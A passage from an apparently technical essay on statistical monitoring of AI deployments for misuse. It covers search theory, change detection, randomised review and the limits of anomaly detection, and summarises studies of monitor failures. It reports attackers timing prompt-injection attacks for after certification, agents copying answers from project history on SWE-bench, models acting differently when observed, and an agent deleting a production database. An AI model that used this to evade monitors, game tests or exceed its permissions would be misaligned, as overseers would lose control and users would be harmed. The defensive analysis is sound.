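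The best plan changes if the developer only needs to know where the technique is, for instance to decide which product to suspend, and doesn't need an example of it. Richardson reports a result by Joseph Kadane that in many cases the searcher should look everywhere except the most likely place, and guess that place if the search fails. If the technique is certainly in one of the two places, a developer that reads 3,000 business sessions and names the app if it finds nothing will be right 99% of the time, compared with 96% if it reads 3,000 app sessions and names the business customers if it finds nothing.

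### Knowing that some accounts are affected before knowing which

A harm can also affect many accounts so slightly that none stands out. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies when an observer can detect such a pattern. One of its examples is a biological attack, where health officials want to notice that a few districts have slightly too many sick people before any one district has an alarming number.

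In their model, each of *n* accounts has a suspicion score. The scores of ordinary accounts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A small share ε of accounts is affected, and their scores follow the same curve shifted upwards by μ. Donoho and Jin express the two quantities in terms of *n*:

ε = *n*^(−β) and μ = √(2*r* ln *n*)

A larger β means that affected accounts are rarer, and a larger *r* means that each has a stronger signal. For very large *n*, an observer can reliably tell that some accounts are affected if

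- *r* > β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾;
- *r* > (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1.

Every method fails below this boundary. Identifying individual affected accounts requires a stronger signal, with *r* > β. Between the two boundaries, the observer can tell that some accounts are affected but cannot identify most of them.

Suppose that 250 of a million accounts are affected and that their scores are 2.9 standard deviations higher on average. Then β is about 0.60 and *r* is about 0.30. The boundary for detection is *r* = 0.10, a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations, and the boundary for identification is *r* = 0.60, a shift of about 4.1. The shift of 2.9 lies between the two. The formula √(2 ln *n*) puts the highest score that noise alone would produce among a million ordinary accounts at about 5.3, although it is usually a little under 5. A typical affected account therefore scores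 far below the highest-scoring unaffected one.

The affected accounts become visible when the developer counts how many accounts exceed a threshold and compares this with the number expected by chance.

| Threshold | Ordinary accounts above it | Affected accounts above it | Excess, in standard deviations of the chance count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1,350 | 115 | 3.1 |
| 3.5 | 233 | 69 | 4.5 |
| 4.0 | 32 | 34 | 6.0 |
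| 4.5 | 3 | 14 | 7.4 |

The developer expects 32 accounts to score above a threshold of 4 by chance, but finds about 66. Chance would almost never produce such a large excess, so something is wrong. But about half of the accounts above the threshold are unaffected, and 216 of the 250 affected accounts are below it. The few accounts with scores near 5 are probably affected, so a reviewer could start with those.

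The developer doesn't know in advance which threshold will show the largest excess. Donoho and Jin's method, higher criticism, calculates the excess at every threshold and takes the largest. For large *n*, it works wherever detection is possible, and it needs no estimate of how many accounts are affected or how strongly. For weak signals, with *r* below ¼, the best threshold is twice the typical score of an affected account, because ordinary accounts become rare faster than affected ones as the threshold rises. In a simulation with a million scores, of which 1,000 were about two standard deviations higher, the method separated the affected data sets well from pure noise.

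Taking the largest of many excesses also makes a false alarm more likely, so the method needs a stricter limit. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated pure noise to find that limit. With 125,000 scores, the more stable version of their statistic exceeded 3.3 only 5% of the time, and this limit rises very slowly with the number of scores. The excess of 6.0 in the table is well above 3.3.

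The calculation depends on knowing precisely how ordinary accounts' scores are distributed. If the standard deviation of those scores were 1.05 instead of 1, about 70 ordinary accounts would exceed a threshold of 4 with no harm present. A 5% error in the assumed spread would look the same as 250 affected accounts. Donoho and Jin met this problem in genetic data and rescaled the scores using the data's own mean and spread. In 2004 they also noted that signals close to the boundary can require enormous samples, and they left open whether their motivating examples were realistic. The basic model also assumes that scores are independent, but a popular new prompt or a model update can raise the scores of thousands of AI accounts together. For an AI developer, an unexplained excess is therefore a reason to investigate before treating it as evidence of misuse.

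### Pooled evidence, cheap checks and sentinel sites

How much a misused account stands out depends partly on how the developer combines the suspicion scores from its sessions. Suppose each session scores only half a standard deviation above normal, which is too little to notice on its own. If the account has 34 sessions with independent noise, the developer can add up their scores and divide by √34 to get a combined signal of 0.5 × √34, or about 2.9 standard deviations. Pooling sessions is one way to address the concern that cooperating agents could do harm in portions too small for a monitor to notice.

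Pooling a suspicious session with ordinary ones hides the signal. If only one of the 34 sessions is suspicious, by three standard deviations, the combined score rises by only about 0.5. A developer can keep both the highest single score and the combined score for each account. An attacker who spreads work across many accounts defeats both measures, so the developer then has to group sessions by something the accounts share, such as a payment method or the server under attack. Each extra grouping also makes a false alert more likely.

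The developer must also choose between a quick check of every session and a careful review of a few. In the deployment with a million sessions and ten harmful ones a day, a quick check with 30% recall on every session catches three a day, while a careful review with 95% recall on 10,000 random sessions catches about one every ten days. The quick check catches far more harm, but it may miss a whole class of harm every time, and the developer can't discover this from its alerts. Random review has some chance of finding any class of harm, including those no one wrote a rule for, and shows roughly what the quick check misses. A sensible design therefore runs the quick check on every session, then reviews the sessions it flags and a random sample of those it passes. Reviewing 10,000 random sessions a day reveals little about very rare harms, so the developer can sample more heavily where one failure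 would do the most damage, for example among agents with access to passwords or payments.

Public health officials often use a third arrangement called sentinel surveillance. For influenza, they choose a limited number of clinics to test patients with flu-like illness and report on them in detail, instead of asking every clinic to do this. Officials can use the data to see which strains are circulating and whether cases are rising. For some infections, they choose sites where exposure is likely. For example, they have kept chickens in areas with many mosquitoes and tested the birds' blood for West Nile virus.

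An AI developer could similarly arrange full logging and careful review with a small group of customers and internal teams. Suppose a new harm reaches 2% of 10,000 customers. A random group of 50 sentinel customers would include at least one affected customer 64% of the time. If the harm is confined to one customer, the chance is only 0.5%. Sentinel sites are suited to harms that spread, such as a shared technique for getting past safeguards or a fault in a new model version, but poorly suited to a single targeted attack. Customers who volunteer for close monitoring may also be unusually careful, which would make the deployment look safer than it is. Choosing early adopters and users with broad permissions would help the developer find harms sooner, but their harm rate wouldn't represent everyone else's.

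### Inspection when the danger adapts

The search plans described so far assume that the harm does not respond to the search. Nakai (1988) distinguishes a search target that stays still or moves by a fixed rule from one that deliberately evades the searcher, which researchers generally study using game theory. Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, who built a scheduling system for US air marshals, point out that any fixed assignment of limited guards leaves predictable gaps. They instead randomise the assignments, giving more protection to the targets that are more valuable.

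Suppose an inspection team can cover one of two places each day. An inspection always stops an attack, but a missed attack causes a loss of 4 in the first place and 1 in the second. If the team always guards the first place, an attacker who has watched the team will attack the second and cause a loss of 1. If the team tosses a fair coin each day, the attacker prefers the first place, where the expected loss is half of 4, or 2. If the team chooses the first place with probability 0.8, the expected loss is 0.8 in either place (0.2 × 4 in the first, 0.8 × 1 in the second). Knowing these probabilities doesn't help the attacker, as long as the day's choice stays secret. Randomising evenly is worse here than a fixed plan, and randomising in proportion to the possible loss is better than both.

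Los Angeles International Airport has used this idea since August 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the software, ARMOR, which schedules police checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its terminals. Police had previously run one checkpoint a day, kept it in place all day, and repeated the locations in a fixed order, so an observer could have predicted the next one. With ARMOR, security experts estimate the losses and gains from an attack on each target, and the software calculates the best random schedule against attackers who can observe the pattern.

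*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) collects the evidence on whether ARMOR works. In the mathematical model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams on an evenly random one. In laboratory experiments, paid volunteers played attackers trying to take gold guarded by pirates, and ARMOR's schedules protected the gold better than evenly random ones in every condition. Both results support weighting the schedule by what is at stake. But the first depends on the same assumptions that produced the schedule, and in the second, volunteers may not behave like terrorists.

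The evidence from the airport is much weaker. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at checkpoints. Taylor and colleagues report five arrests, although they list three of the seven stops as ending without an arrest. They call the data encouraging but "not conclusive". They give no comparable count from before ARMOR, and a larger budget had meanwhile allowed the police to run several checkpoints a day, which alone could have increased the number of finds. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints or how many attacks the schedule deterred. The researchers had no access to arrest figures for the airport's other security measures, and nobody had measured the cost of using ARMOR.

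The same approach could help an AI developer decide which sessions to review carefully. An attacker who learns that reviewers read only long sessions, or only those from new accounts, can avoid them. The developer should therefore give every session some chance of review, and a higher chance where undetected harm would be more serious. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being observed, so nothing in a session should reveal whether it has been selected. Selecting sessions afterwards from stored logs prevents this, but delays detection.

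### Cost, privacy and mistaken beliefs

Wider monitoring costs money, and participants in the NIST workshops listed computing, staff and administrative work among the obstacles, according to Rao and colleagues. A developer can use search theory to estimate how much further reading would help. In the example with 3,000 sessions, reading 1,000 more would raise the chance of finding the technique from 82% to 89%, and another 1,000 would raise it to 93%. The developer can compare these gains with the cost of the reviewers' time and the damage the technique could do, since at some point the money is better spent on limiting that damage.

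The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Pooling requires a developer to link sessions that a user may have expected to stay separate, and careful review requires someone to read them. Rao and colleagues cite a concern that even an anonymous identifier can expose a user when an incident report includes times and details of activity. Privacy promises to business customers can also prevent a developer from sharing logs. One way to limit these problems is to begin with aggregates. Higher criticism needs only a list of scores, so a developer could run it without names and open individual sessions only if there is an excess. Some monitoring tools already publish only summaries of how people use a system. But summaries lose detail, and finding the affected accounts still requires someone to look at individual users, many of them innocent.

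Random inspection changes who gets searched. According to Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008), ARMOR took away much of the officers' discretion over which cars to search, so airport employees were searched more than before, which the head of the airport police said they had not been used to. Random selection leaves less room for prejudice or favouritism, but it subjects more people to inspection without a particular reason to suspect them.

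The probabilities behind a search plan may also be wrong. The 82% in the example is a subjective detection probability, meaning that it is calculated from the developer's own beliefs. The searcher's real chance of success can differ from it. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) is about this difference. If the technique was really 80% likely to be among the business customers, the same plan would have only a 62% chance of finding it. An even split would have a 78% chance in both cases. Compared with the uneven plan, it lowers the chance of success by about four points if the developer's beliefs are right and raises it by about 16 if they are reversed. The uneven plan is better as long as the true probability for the app is above two-thirds.

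Richardson noted in 1986 that search theory still lacked systematic methods for building these probabilities from conflicting opinions. A developer can limit the harm from wrong probabilities by updating the plan after every failed search and reserving some effort for places that seem unlikely. Updating cannot help with a place the developer has left off the list, because its probability starts at zero and stays there however many searches fail elsewhere. The list therefore needs an entry for places nobody has thought of, and the developer has to put some effort into identifying them.

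## Unknown time: detecting a change whose moment is not known

A developer who watches the right place still has to notice when something there changes. The examples so far have mostly assumed a steady rate of harm, but a new model version or a newly shared technique can raise the rate suddenly. Suppose a monitor normally flags 0.1% of sessions, nearly all of them harmless, and at some unknown moment the share doubles to 0.2%. If the developer reacts to every small rise, most alarms will be due to chance, but the harm continues while they wait to be certain.

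Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after behaviour changes, with few false alarms before then. A false alarm here is a mistaken announcement that behaviour has changed, not a harmless session that the monitor flags. Statisticians usually measure how often false alarms occur by the average number of observations between them.

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces the field to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Walter Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when the latest measurement fell outside set limits. These charts are easy to run, but *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) notes that they ignore earlier measurements and so can be slow to reveal a small change. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence over time instead.

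### Page's cumulative sum

Page's method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, needs a description of normal behaviour and a description of the changed behaviour. For each new observation, the developer does the following:

1. Divide the probability of the observation after the change by its probability before the change, and take the logarithm. The result is the log-likelihood ratio.
2. Add it to a running sum, which starts at zero.
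3. If the sum is now negative, reset it to zero.
4. If the sum has reached a threshold *b*, raise an alarm.

If *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the probabilities before and after the change, the sum after observation *n* is

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ln[*f*₁(*x*ₙ) / *f*₀(*x*ₙ)])

In the example, a flagged session is twice as probable after the change, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693. An unflagged session is slightly less probable after the change (99.8% instead of 99.9%), so it subtracts about 0.001. A short run of sessions might look like this.

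| Sessions | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 300 unflagged | −0.300 | 0.393 |
| One flagged | +0.693 | 1.086 |
| 200 unflagged | −0.200 | 0.886 |
| One flagged | +0.693 | 1.579 |
| 2,000 unflagged | −2.003, then reset | 0 |

The sum tends to fall before the change and rise after it. Without the reset, a million normal sessions would lower it to about −307, and after the change it would need about 800,000 sessions to return to zero. The reset discards this old evidence that sessions were normal. It has the same effect as checking, after every session, whether a change at any earlier moment would explain the data since then much better than no change, so the developer doesn't have to guess when the change happened.

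### The trade-off between delay and false alarms

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Gary Lorden quantified this trade-off in 1971. With a threshold of *b*, false alarms are on average at least *e*^*b* observations apart.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain the proof using a hypothetical developer who starts a separate test at every session. Each test adds up the log-likelihood ratios from its first session onwards without a reset. If nothing has changed, each test has a chance of at most *e*^(−*b*) of ever reaching *b*. The cumulative sum raises an alarm as soon as any test reaches *b*, and Lorden showed that the average wait for this false alarm is at least 1 divided by the chance for a single test, and so at least *e*^*b* sessions.

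The delay after a real change is about

*b* / *D*

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per observation once behaviour has changed. It measures how much evidence a typical observation supplies. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) puts the formula into words: a limit on false alarms fixes how much evidence a detector must collect, and dividing that by the evidence per observation gives the delay. Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, no method can do substantially better. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the cumulative sum is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard if the developer sets the threshold to give exactly the permitted rate of false alarms.

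Lorden's standard is strict because it measures the average delay for the worst moment of change after the worst run of earlier observations. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a later result by Moustakides that this average equals the delay against an adversary who sees all the observations and chooses when to start. For the cumulative sum, the worst moment is when the sum is at zero. An attacker who can read the sum can therefore do no better than to start when it is at zero, provided the developer has described the attack correctly.

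### A doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%

In the example, *D* is

0.002 × ln(0.002/0.001) + 0.998 × ln(0.998/0.999) ≈ 0.00039

Suppose the developer allows one false alarm per million sessions. Setting *e*^*b* to a million gives *b* ≈ 13.8, and 13.8 divided by 0.00039 is about 36,000 sessions. By then the monitor has flagged about 72 sessions, 36 of which it would have flagged without the change.

This estimate is cautious, because *e*^*b* is only a guaranteed minimum for the average number of sessions between false alarms. Most sessions are unflagged and barely move the sum, so in a million sessions it has far fewer than a million real opportunities to cross the threshold by chance. In this example, when *b* is 13.8, the average, calculated directly, is about four billion sessions. A threshold of about 5.5 gives one false alarm per million sessions and detects the doubling after about 12,000 sessions.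 The developer can find such a threshold by simulating normal traffic.

A Shewhart chart can detect a change almost as quickly as a cumulative sum if the developer knows what to expect. A chart that counts flagged sessions in batches of 1,000 and raises an alarm at six would take about 60,000 sessions to detect the doubling. With batches of 10,000 and an alarm at 19, it would take about 16,000. A cumulative sum with a similar rate of false alarms takes about 14,000, and the developer doesn't have to choose a batch size.

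Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 6,000 sessions to the delay in Lorden's formula, because *b* grows with the logarithm of the gap between false alarms. The size of the change matters much more. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that the delay is inversely proportional to the divergence, so small changes take a long time to detect. The following delays all use *b* = 13.8.

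| New flagged share | Sessions before detection | At a million sessions a day | At 10,000 sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.4 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 0.2% | 36,000 | 51 minutes | 3.6 days |
| 0.15% | 128,000 | 3 hours | 13 days |
| 0.11% | 2.9 million | 2.9 days | 9 months |

A large rise in harm can barely change the share of sessions flagged. If the number of harmful sessions in the million-session deployment doubles from ten to twenty a day, the daily count from the monitor with 90% recall rises only from about 1,009 to 1,018. A cumulative sum tuned to one false alarm a year would take about seven weeks to detect this. If the developer instead counts only the sessions that a second, independent check also flags, the daily count rises from 18 to 26, and detection takes about three days. Besides saving reviewers' time, the second check removes harmless sessions that would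 hide a change.

### When the delay is longer than the harm

Whether 51 minutes is fast enough depends on how soon the harm becomes irreversible. If users find a new way to get advice on fraud, the developer may still have time to close the gap before most of them act on the advice. Other harms are complete within one session. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI coding assistant that wiped a startup's production database in July 2025 during a migration that should have been routine. A chart of flagged sessions could not have prevented this, because the damage was complete before the session could be counted.

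Statistical detection, human review and the response must all finish before the harm becomes irreversible. If they take too long, a different statistical test will not help much, because the cumulative sum already detects changes almost as fast as possible. The developer can accept more false alarms, but this saves little time because the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. The developer can also slow the action down, for instance by keeping deleted data for a week, or require approval before it happens. A later section describes the delays observed in the incidents of 2026.

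More evidence per observation also shortens the delay, and the developer can get it by observing steps within a session instead of whole sessions. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* uses change detection to find when a language model's text starts to contain invented claims. It combines 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word) and estimates the divergence at about 3.5 per token, about 9,000 times the 0.00039 per session in the example. At the paper's false alarm rate, the minimum delay is little more than one token. The divergence estimate depends on a simplified statistical model of the measurements, and the minimum delay is a theoretical limit rather than a detector's measured performance.

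### Unknown changes and slow drift

A cumulative sum designed to detect one size of change can miss a smaller one. In the example, the sum rises on average only if the flagged share exceeds about 0.144%. At a million sessions a day, an attacker who raises the share from 0.1% to 0.14% adds 400 flagged sessions a day, but the sum still tends downwards, so an alarm depends on a chance cluster of flagged sessions.

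One remedy for not knowing the change in advance is to keep a cumulative sum for each of, say, ten possible changes and raise an alarm when any sum reaches its threshold. Raising every threshold by ln 10, or 2.3, preserves the limit on false alarms. If the doubling is among the ten, the delay given by Lorden's formula increases modestly, from 36,000 sessions to 42,000.

Veeravalli and Banerjee describe two more general methods. A mixture test averages the likelihood ratios over all the changes the developer considers possible, giving more weight to the likelier ones. A generalised likelihood ratio test uses whichever change fits the data best. Under suitable conditions, and when false alarms are rare, both detect the change about as quickly as a test designed for it. They need more computing because they generally can't be reduced to a simple running sum and must reuse past observations.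 Some versions reduce the work by using only a limited window of those observations.

These methods can detect a new behaviour only if it affects what the developer measures. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) states in its definitions that the divergence between the distributions before and after the change is zero only if they are identical. If an attack does not change the distribution of suspicion scores, the developer cannot detect it from those scores, however many sessions are monitored.

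Slow drift is hard to detect because it supplies little evidence at first. Suppose the flagged share rises each day by 1% of its original level, from 1,000 flagged sessions to 1,010, then 1,020. A test designed for this pattern would collect 13.8 units of evidence in about nine days, while the sum designed for a sudden doubling would not begin to rise on average until day 44. A developer who compares each day only with the day before may never notice the drift, because ten more flagged sessions is well within the chance variation of about 32. Updating the baseline from recent data causes the same problem, because the new baseline includes the drift. The developer should therefore also keep an old baseline for comparison.

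A baseline can also be too low. If the flagged share is normally 0.15% at weekends, a sum that assumes 0.1% every day would probably raise an alarm each weekend. The simple formulas assume that sessions are independent. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe extensions for dependent observations, but the developer then has to model the dependence.

### Tests that remain valid however often one looks

Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. An ordinary significance test's 5% false alarm rate applies to one planned look at the data. If the developer runs a new 5% test on each day's data, the chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks is 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

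A test valid at any time avoids this. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the harm rate is at or below a reference level. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio after each observation. If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, whatever has happened so far. The chance that the stake *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α, by Ville's inequality. If the developer raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment is therefore at most 5%, even if the developer checks after every session.

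This guarantee is stronger than that of the cumulative sum, which will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. But the stake never resets. It shrinks during a long quiet period, and gains during a later attack must first make up for those losses. The test therefore suits an agent's task or trial period of limited length, while the cumulative sum suits a product that runs for years.

### An adversary who waits for the inspection to end

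Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who chooses the moment of change to avoid detection. An evaluator tests a system, certifies it and stops watching. An attacker who can interfere with the system's inputs does nothing until then and attacks afterwards. Before certification, the evaluator's data look exactly like data from an unattacked system, so a stricter test cannot tell the two apart. If attacks raise the chance of a violation per task from *p* to *v*, and the certificate permits *H* unwatched tasks, the expected number of extra violations is

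*H*(*v* − *p*) × the probability of certification

Singh tested this on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an AI agent reads. All 48 test histories led to certification, and each then continued for four tasks with the attack and four without it. There were 96 violations in the 192 tasks with the attack and none in the 191 completed tasks without it. One other task without the attack timed out.

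The attacker may not need to know when inspection ends. In another experiment, a language model directing the attacks received a hint before each task that was right 80% of the time. Its estimate of the probability that inspection was over averaged 0.07 before certification and 0.74 afterwards. There were 2.07 observed violations per run of eight unwatched tasks, compared with 1.41 for a model that received random hints. When Singh counted tasks with unclear outcomes in the least favourable way, the difference was no longer statistically clear.

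Singh proposes to keep monitoring with a test that is valid at any time and averages over many possible violation rates, and to shut the agent down permanently when the test raises an alarm. This limits how far violations can exceed the reference rate, even if the attacker knows the rule and can see the current stake. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. In calculations for 100 trials, using reference rates from two simulated robot tasks, the worst-case excess was about 14 violations in both. With a test for only one alternative rate, it was 35 in the first task and 24 in the second.

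He then ran 48 matched deployments of 24 tasks each against such an attacker. Monitoring reduced violations per deployment from 12.00 to 3.81 and shut down 45 of the 48 deployments. The single-alternative test allowed 4.71 violations per deployment. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 deployments without attacks.

Much of the reduction in violations came from running fewer tasks: the average fell from 24.00 to 12.21. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about six violations, so shutting down early accounts for roughly 70% of the improvement. The clean controls are also limited evidence of a low false alarm rate. By the rule of three, no alarms in 48 deployments is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 6%, and an agent that almost never commits violations is unlikely to trigger a false alarm.

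Singh also assumes a trustworthy record of whether each task ended in a violation, but a developer with a million sessions a day has only a monitor whose alerts are mostly false. Violations in half of all attacked tasks are also far easier to detect than ten harmful sessions in a million. The tasks were simulated, and the data are not public. A permanent shutdown also cannot undo earlier violations. The experiment supports continued monitoring after certification, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on rare harms in live use.

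### Scoring monitors by when they detect harm

Recall counts an alert at the last step of a run as a success, even if the damage happened at the first. Felicia and colleagues built StepShield to measure this delay. It contains 9,429 runs by coding agents, averaging about 13 steps, and marks the first harmful step in every harmful run. The researchers catalogued 127 incident patterns from their own work and public databases, then had GPT-4o and Claude 3 models generate matching harmful and harmless runs. Four annotators with a background in security engineering reviewed the runs.

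The main measure is the early intervention rate, which is the share of the harmful runs flagged by a monitor in which the first alert comes at the first harmful step or at most three steps later. An alert before that step does not count, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong. The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the first harmful step to the alert, so a negative gap means alerts tend to come too early.

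The researchers compared four monitors on 108 harmful and 108 harmless runs built from incident patterns they had not used before. Multiplying recall by the early intervention rate gives the share of all harmful runs that each monitor caught in time.

| Monitor | Recall | False alarm rate | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 steps | 20% |
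| 23 types of behavioural rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 steps | 2% |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 steps | 85% |
| Text patterns, then language model if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 steps | 30% |

The text patterns had high recall, but their timing was no better than flagging a random step, which would score 0.24. They mostly matched harmless code that came before the harm. The combined monitor had lower recall than either part alone, probably because the text patterns cleared some harmful steps before the language model could examine them.

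Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight, but testing one set of patterns is not enough to establish this. The scoring also counts only the first alert in each run. If a monitor flags a harmless step and later flags the harmful one, it gets no credit for the second alert, although a reviewer who had dismissed the first could still act on the second.

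The three-step window is also lenient for some harms, since an alert two steps after an agent deletes a database counts as early. The language model's median gap was zero steps, and it checked each action before the agent carried it out, so it could often have prevented the harm. But its early intervention rate fell to 0.78 for data theft and 0.72 for agents that gave themselves extra permissions. Each of these categories had only about 18 harmful runs.

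Models generated all the runs, which cover only coding agents and are cleaner than real logs. The researchers estimate that 60% of the language model's alerts would be true if 8.1% of runs were harmful, as in their larger test set. In the deployment with ten harmful sessions in a million, the same recall and false alarm rate would produce about 56,000 false alerts a day and fewer than ten true ones. If every alert stopped the agent, the monitor would prevent most of the harm but interrupt more than one in twenty harmless sessions.

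## Unknown route: known patterns, departures from normal, and guarded assets

Before developers can test for a change, they have to choose what to measure, which is hard when the route to harm is unknown. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to answer billing questions and fears the agent will leak customer records. The leak could happen through an email, a web request, a file left in a public folder or some step nobody has thought of. The company can look for actions that resemble earlier leaks, for activity that is unusual for this agent, or for anything that touches the records or leaves the company's network.

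| Way of watching | How it works | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match known patterns | A rule or model compares each action with a list of known misbehaviour, such as emailing a customer list to an outside address | A leak by a route that is not on the list | Harmless work that resembles a listed pattern, such as sending customers their own records |
| Flag departures from normal | A model learns what the agent usually does and flags whatever differs | A leak made up of ordinary-looking actions | A harmless change, such as the first week of a new billing system |
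| Guard the asset | A monitor watches the records and the few points that every leak must cross | A leak of something nobody listed as an asset, or through an exit nobody knew about | Legitimate use of the records or the exit |

With pattern matching, each alert names the suspected misbehaviour, so a reviewer knows what to check, and the developer can measure recall on past cases. But that recall is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect misbehaviour by a route missing from the list.

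*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software. Some agents had copied the official fix from the project's saved history instead of working it out. The researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which they were using as a monitor, and it called the action "a routine investigation step". It recognised the cheating only after they gave it a report describing the problem. Adding the action to a list of known patterns would not be enough, because programmers read a project's history every day, and doing so was cheating here only because the history contained the answer. This is one case, so it doesn't show how often such misses happen.

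### Why no detector is good against every alternative

An obvious remedy is to flag anything abnormal, whether or not it resembles past misbehaviour. But no monitor can do this equally well for every kind of abnormality. For a monitor that compares a batch of activity with a description of normal activity, which statisticians call a goodness-of-fit test, the argument runs as follows:

1. The developer can tolerate only a limited false alarm rate, say 5%. A monitor that ignored the data and raised an alarm 5% of the time would also "detect" 5% of harms, so only detection above 5% is useful.
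2. Activity can depart from normal in many unrelated directions. Sessions may become longer, for example, or involve more passwords, or take place at night.
3. For departures of a given size, any test has a limited total of useful detection to divide among these directions.
4. If the harm could lie in any of a very large number of directions, the test must therefore do little better than chance in most of them.

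The third step is the least obvious. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved it for a standard statistical model. If α is the false alarm rate and *p*ᵢ is the chance of detecting a departure in direction *i*, then

Σ(*p*ᵢ − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(*K*²) − 1)

*K* is the size of the departure, measured by how many standard deviations it would shift the best test for that direction. With a false alarm rate of 5% and a *K* of 3, the right-hand side is about 385. A test that divides its detection equally then has the following limits.

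| Number of possible directions | Chance of detection in each |
|---|---|
| 1, with a test designed for it | 91% |
| 1,000 | At most 67% |
| 10,000 | At most 25% |
| 100,000 | At most 11% |
| 1,000,000 | At most 7% |

The number of directions can realistically be large. If a developer records 1,000 features of each session, any two may start to vary together in a new way, and pairs alone give about 500,000 possibilities.

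More data helps, because *K* grows with the square root of the number of observations. Janssen acknowledges that, with enough data, a general test will usually detect any fixed change. The limit matters when a change is small relative to the available data, as a harm that affects ten sessions in a million usually is.

Every test is therefore more sensitive to some departures than to others, whether or not its user knows which. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common way to compare a sample with an expected distribution, is most sensitive to shifts in the median. A developer who applies it to session lengths may notice that the typical session has become longer but miss a change in only the longest few. Janssen advises statisticians to learn which departures their tests detect best and to choose tests using what they know about the likely departures. Some tests use the data to decide which departures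 to look for, but Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, points out that none of these is superior overall.

A similar problem affects monitors that classify individual cases after learning only from normal ones, a task that machine learning researchers call out-of-distribution detection. No finite set of examples includes all normal activity, so something new may be harmful, or it may be normal activity missing from the examples. The monitor has learned from the same examples in either case, so it classifies the new activity the same way, and in one of the two cases it is wrong.

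Fang, Li and colleagues made this precise in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible level as examples accumulate, at a rate that holds for every combination of normal and abnormal data under consideration. They proved that detection is not learnable when every combination is allowed, because normal and abnormal cases can overlap. For example, reading a project's history can be honest work in one session and cheating in another. Even without overlap, detection is not learnable for many common classifiers, including standard neural networks, unless the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

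Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that a lack of overlap between normal and abnormal cases is not enough to guarantee detection, even if the detector can be of any kind and can keep collecting examples for as long as it needs. They also found that detection works if every abnormal case differs from every normal one by more than a known distance. The monitor can then pass anything within that distance of a known normal example and flag everything else. It never misses an abnormal case, and its false alarms decline as examples accumulate. If normal activity also stays within a limited range, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

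That number can be impractically large. If normal activity spans ten times the known distance on each of two measurements, the examples have to cover roughly 100 regions. With ten independent measurements, the figure is about ten billion. Real activity usually occupies only a small part of that space, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may succeed because real data have favourable properties like this one. But the guarantee depends on the distance between attacks and normal activity, which an attacker can remove by imitating normal activity.

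### What every route must achieve

These impossibility results are based on treating every departure from normal as a possible harm, but an agent can cause a particular harm only by completing certain steps. To leak customer records, it must obtain them and get them out of the company's network, whatever it does in between. The developer can therefore follow Janssen's advice to use knowledge of the likely alternatives by concentrating on those two steps.

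The developer can find the points to watch by drawing the system as a network in which lines show how data can move between databases, tools and servers. A cut is a set of points chosen so that every route from the records to the outside passes through at least one of them. By Menger's theorem, a result in graph theory, the number of points in the smallest cut equals the largest number of routes that share no point along the way. If emails, web requests and file uploads all leave through one gateway, a monitor there covers every route through the system, including routes nobody has thought of. If an engineer then connects another server directly to the internet, the smallest cut has two points, and the gateway monitor misses every leak through the new connection.

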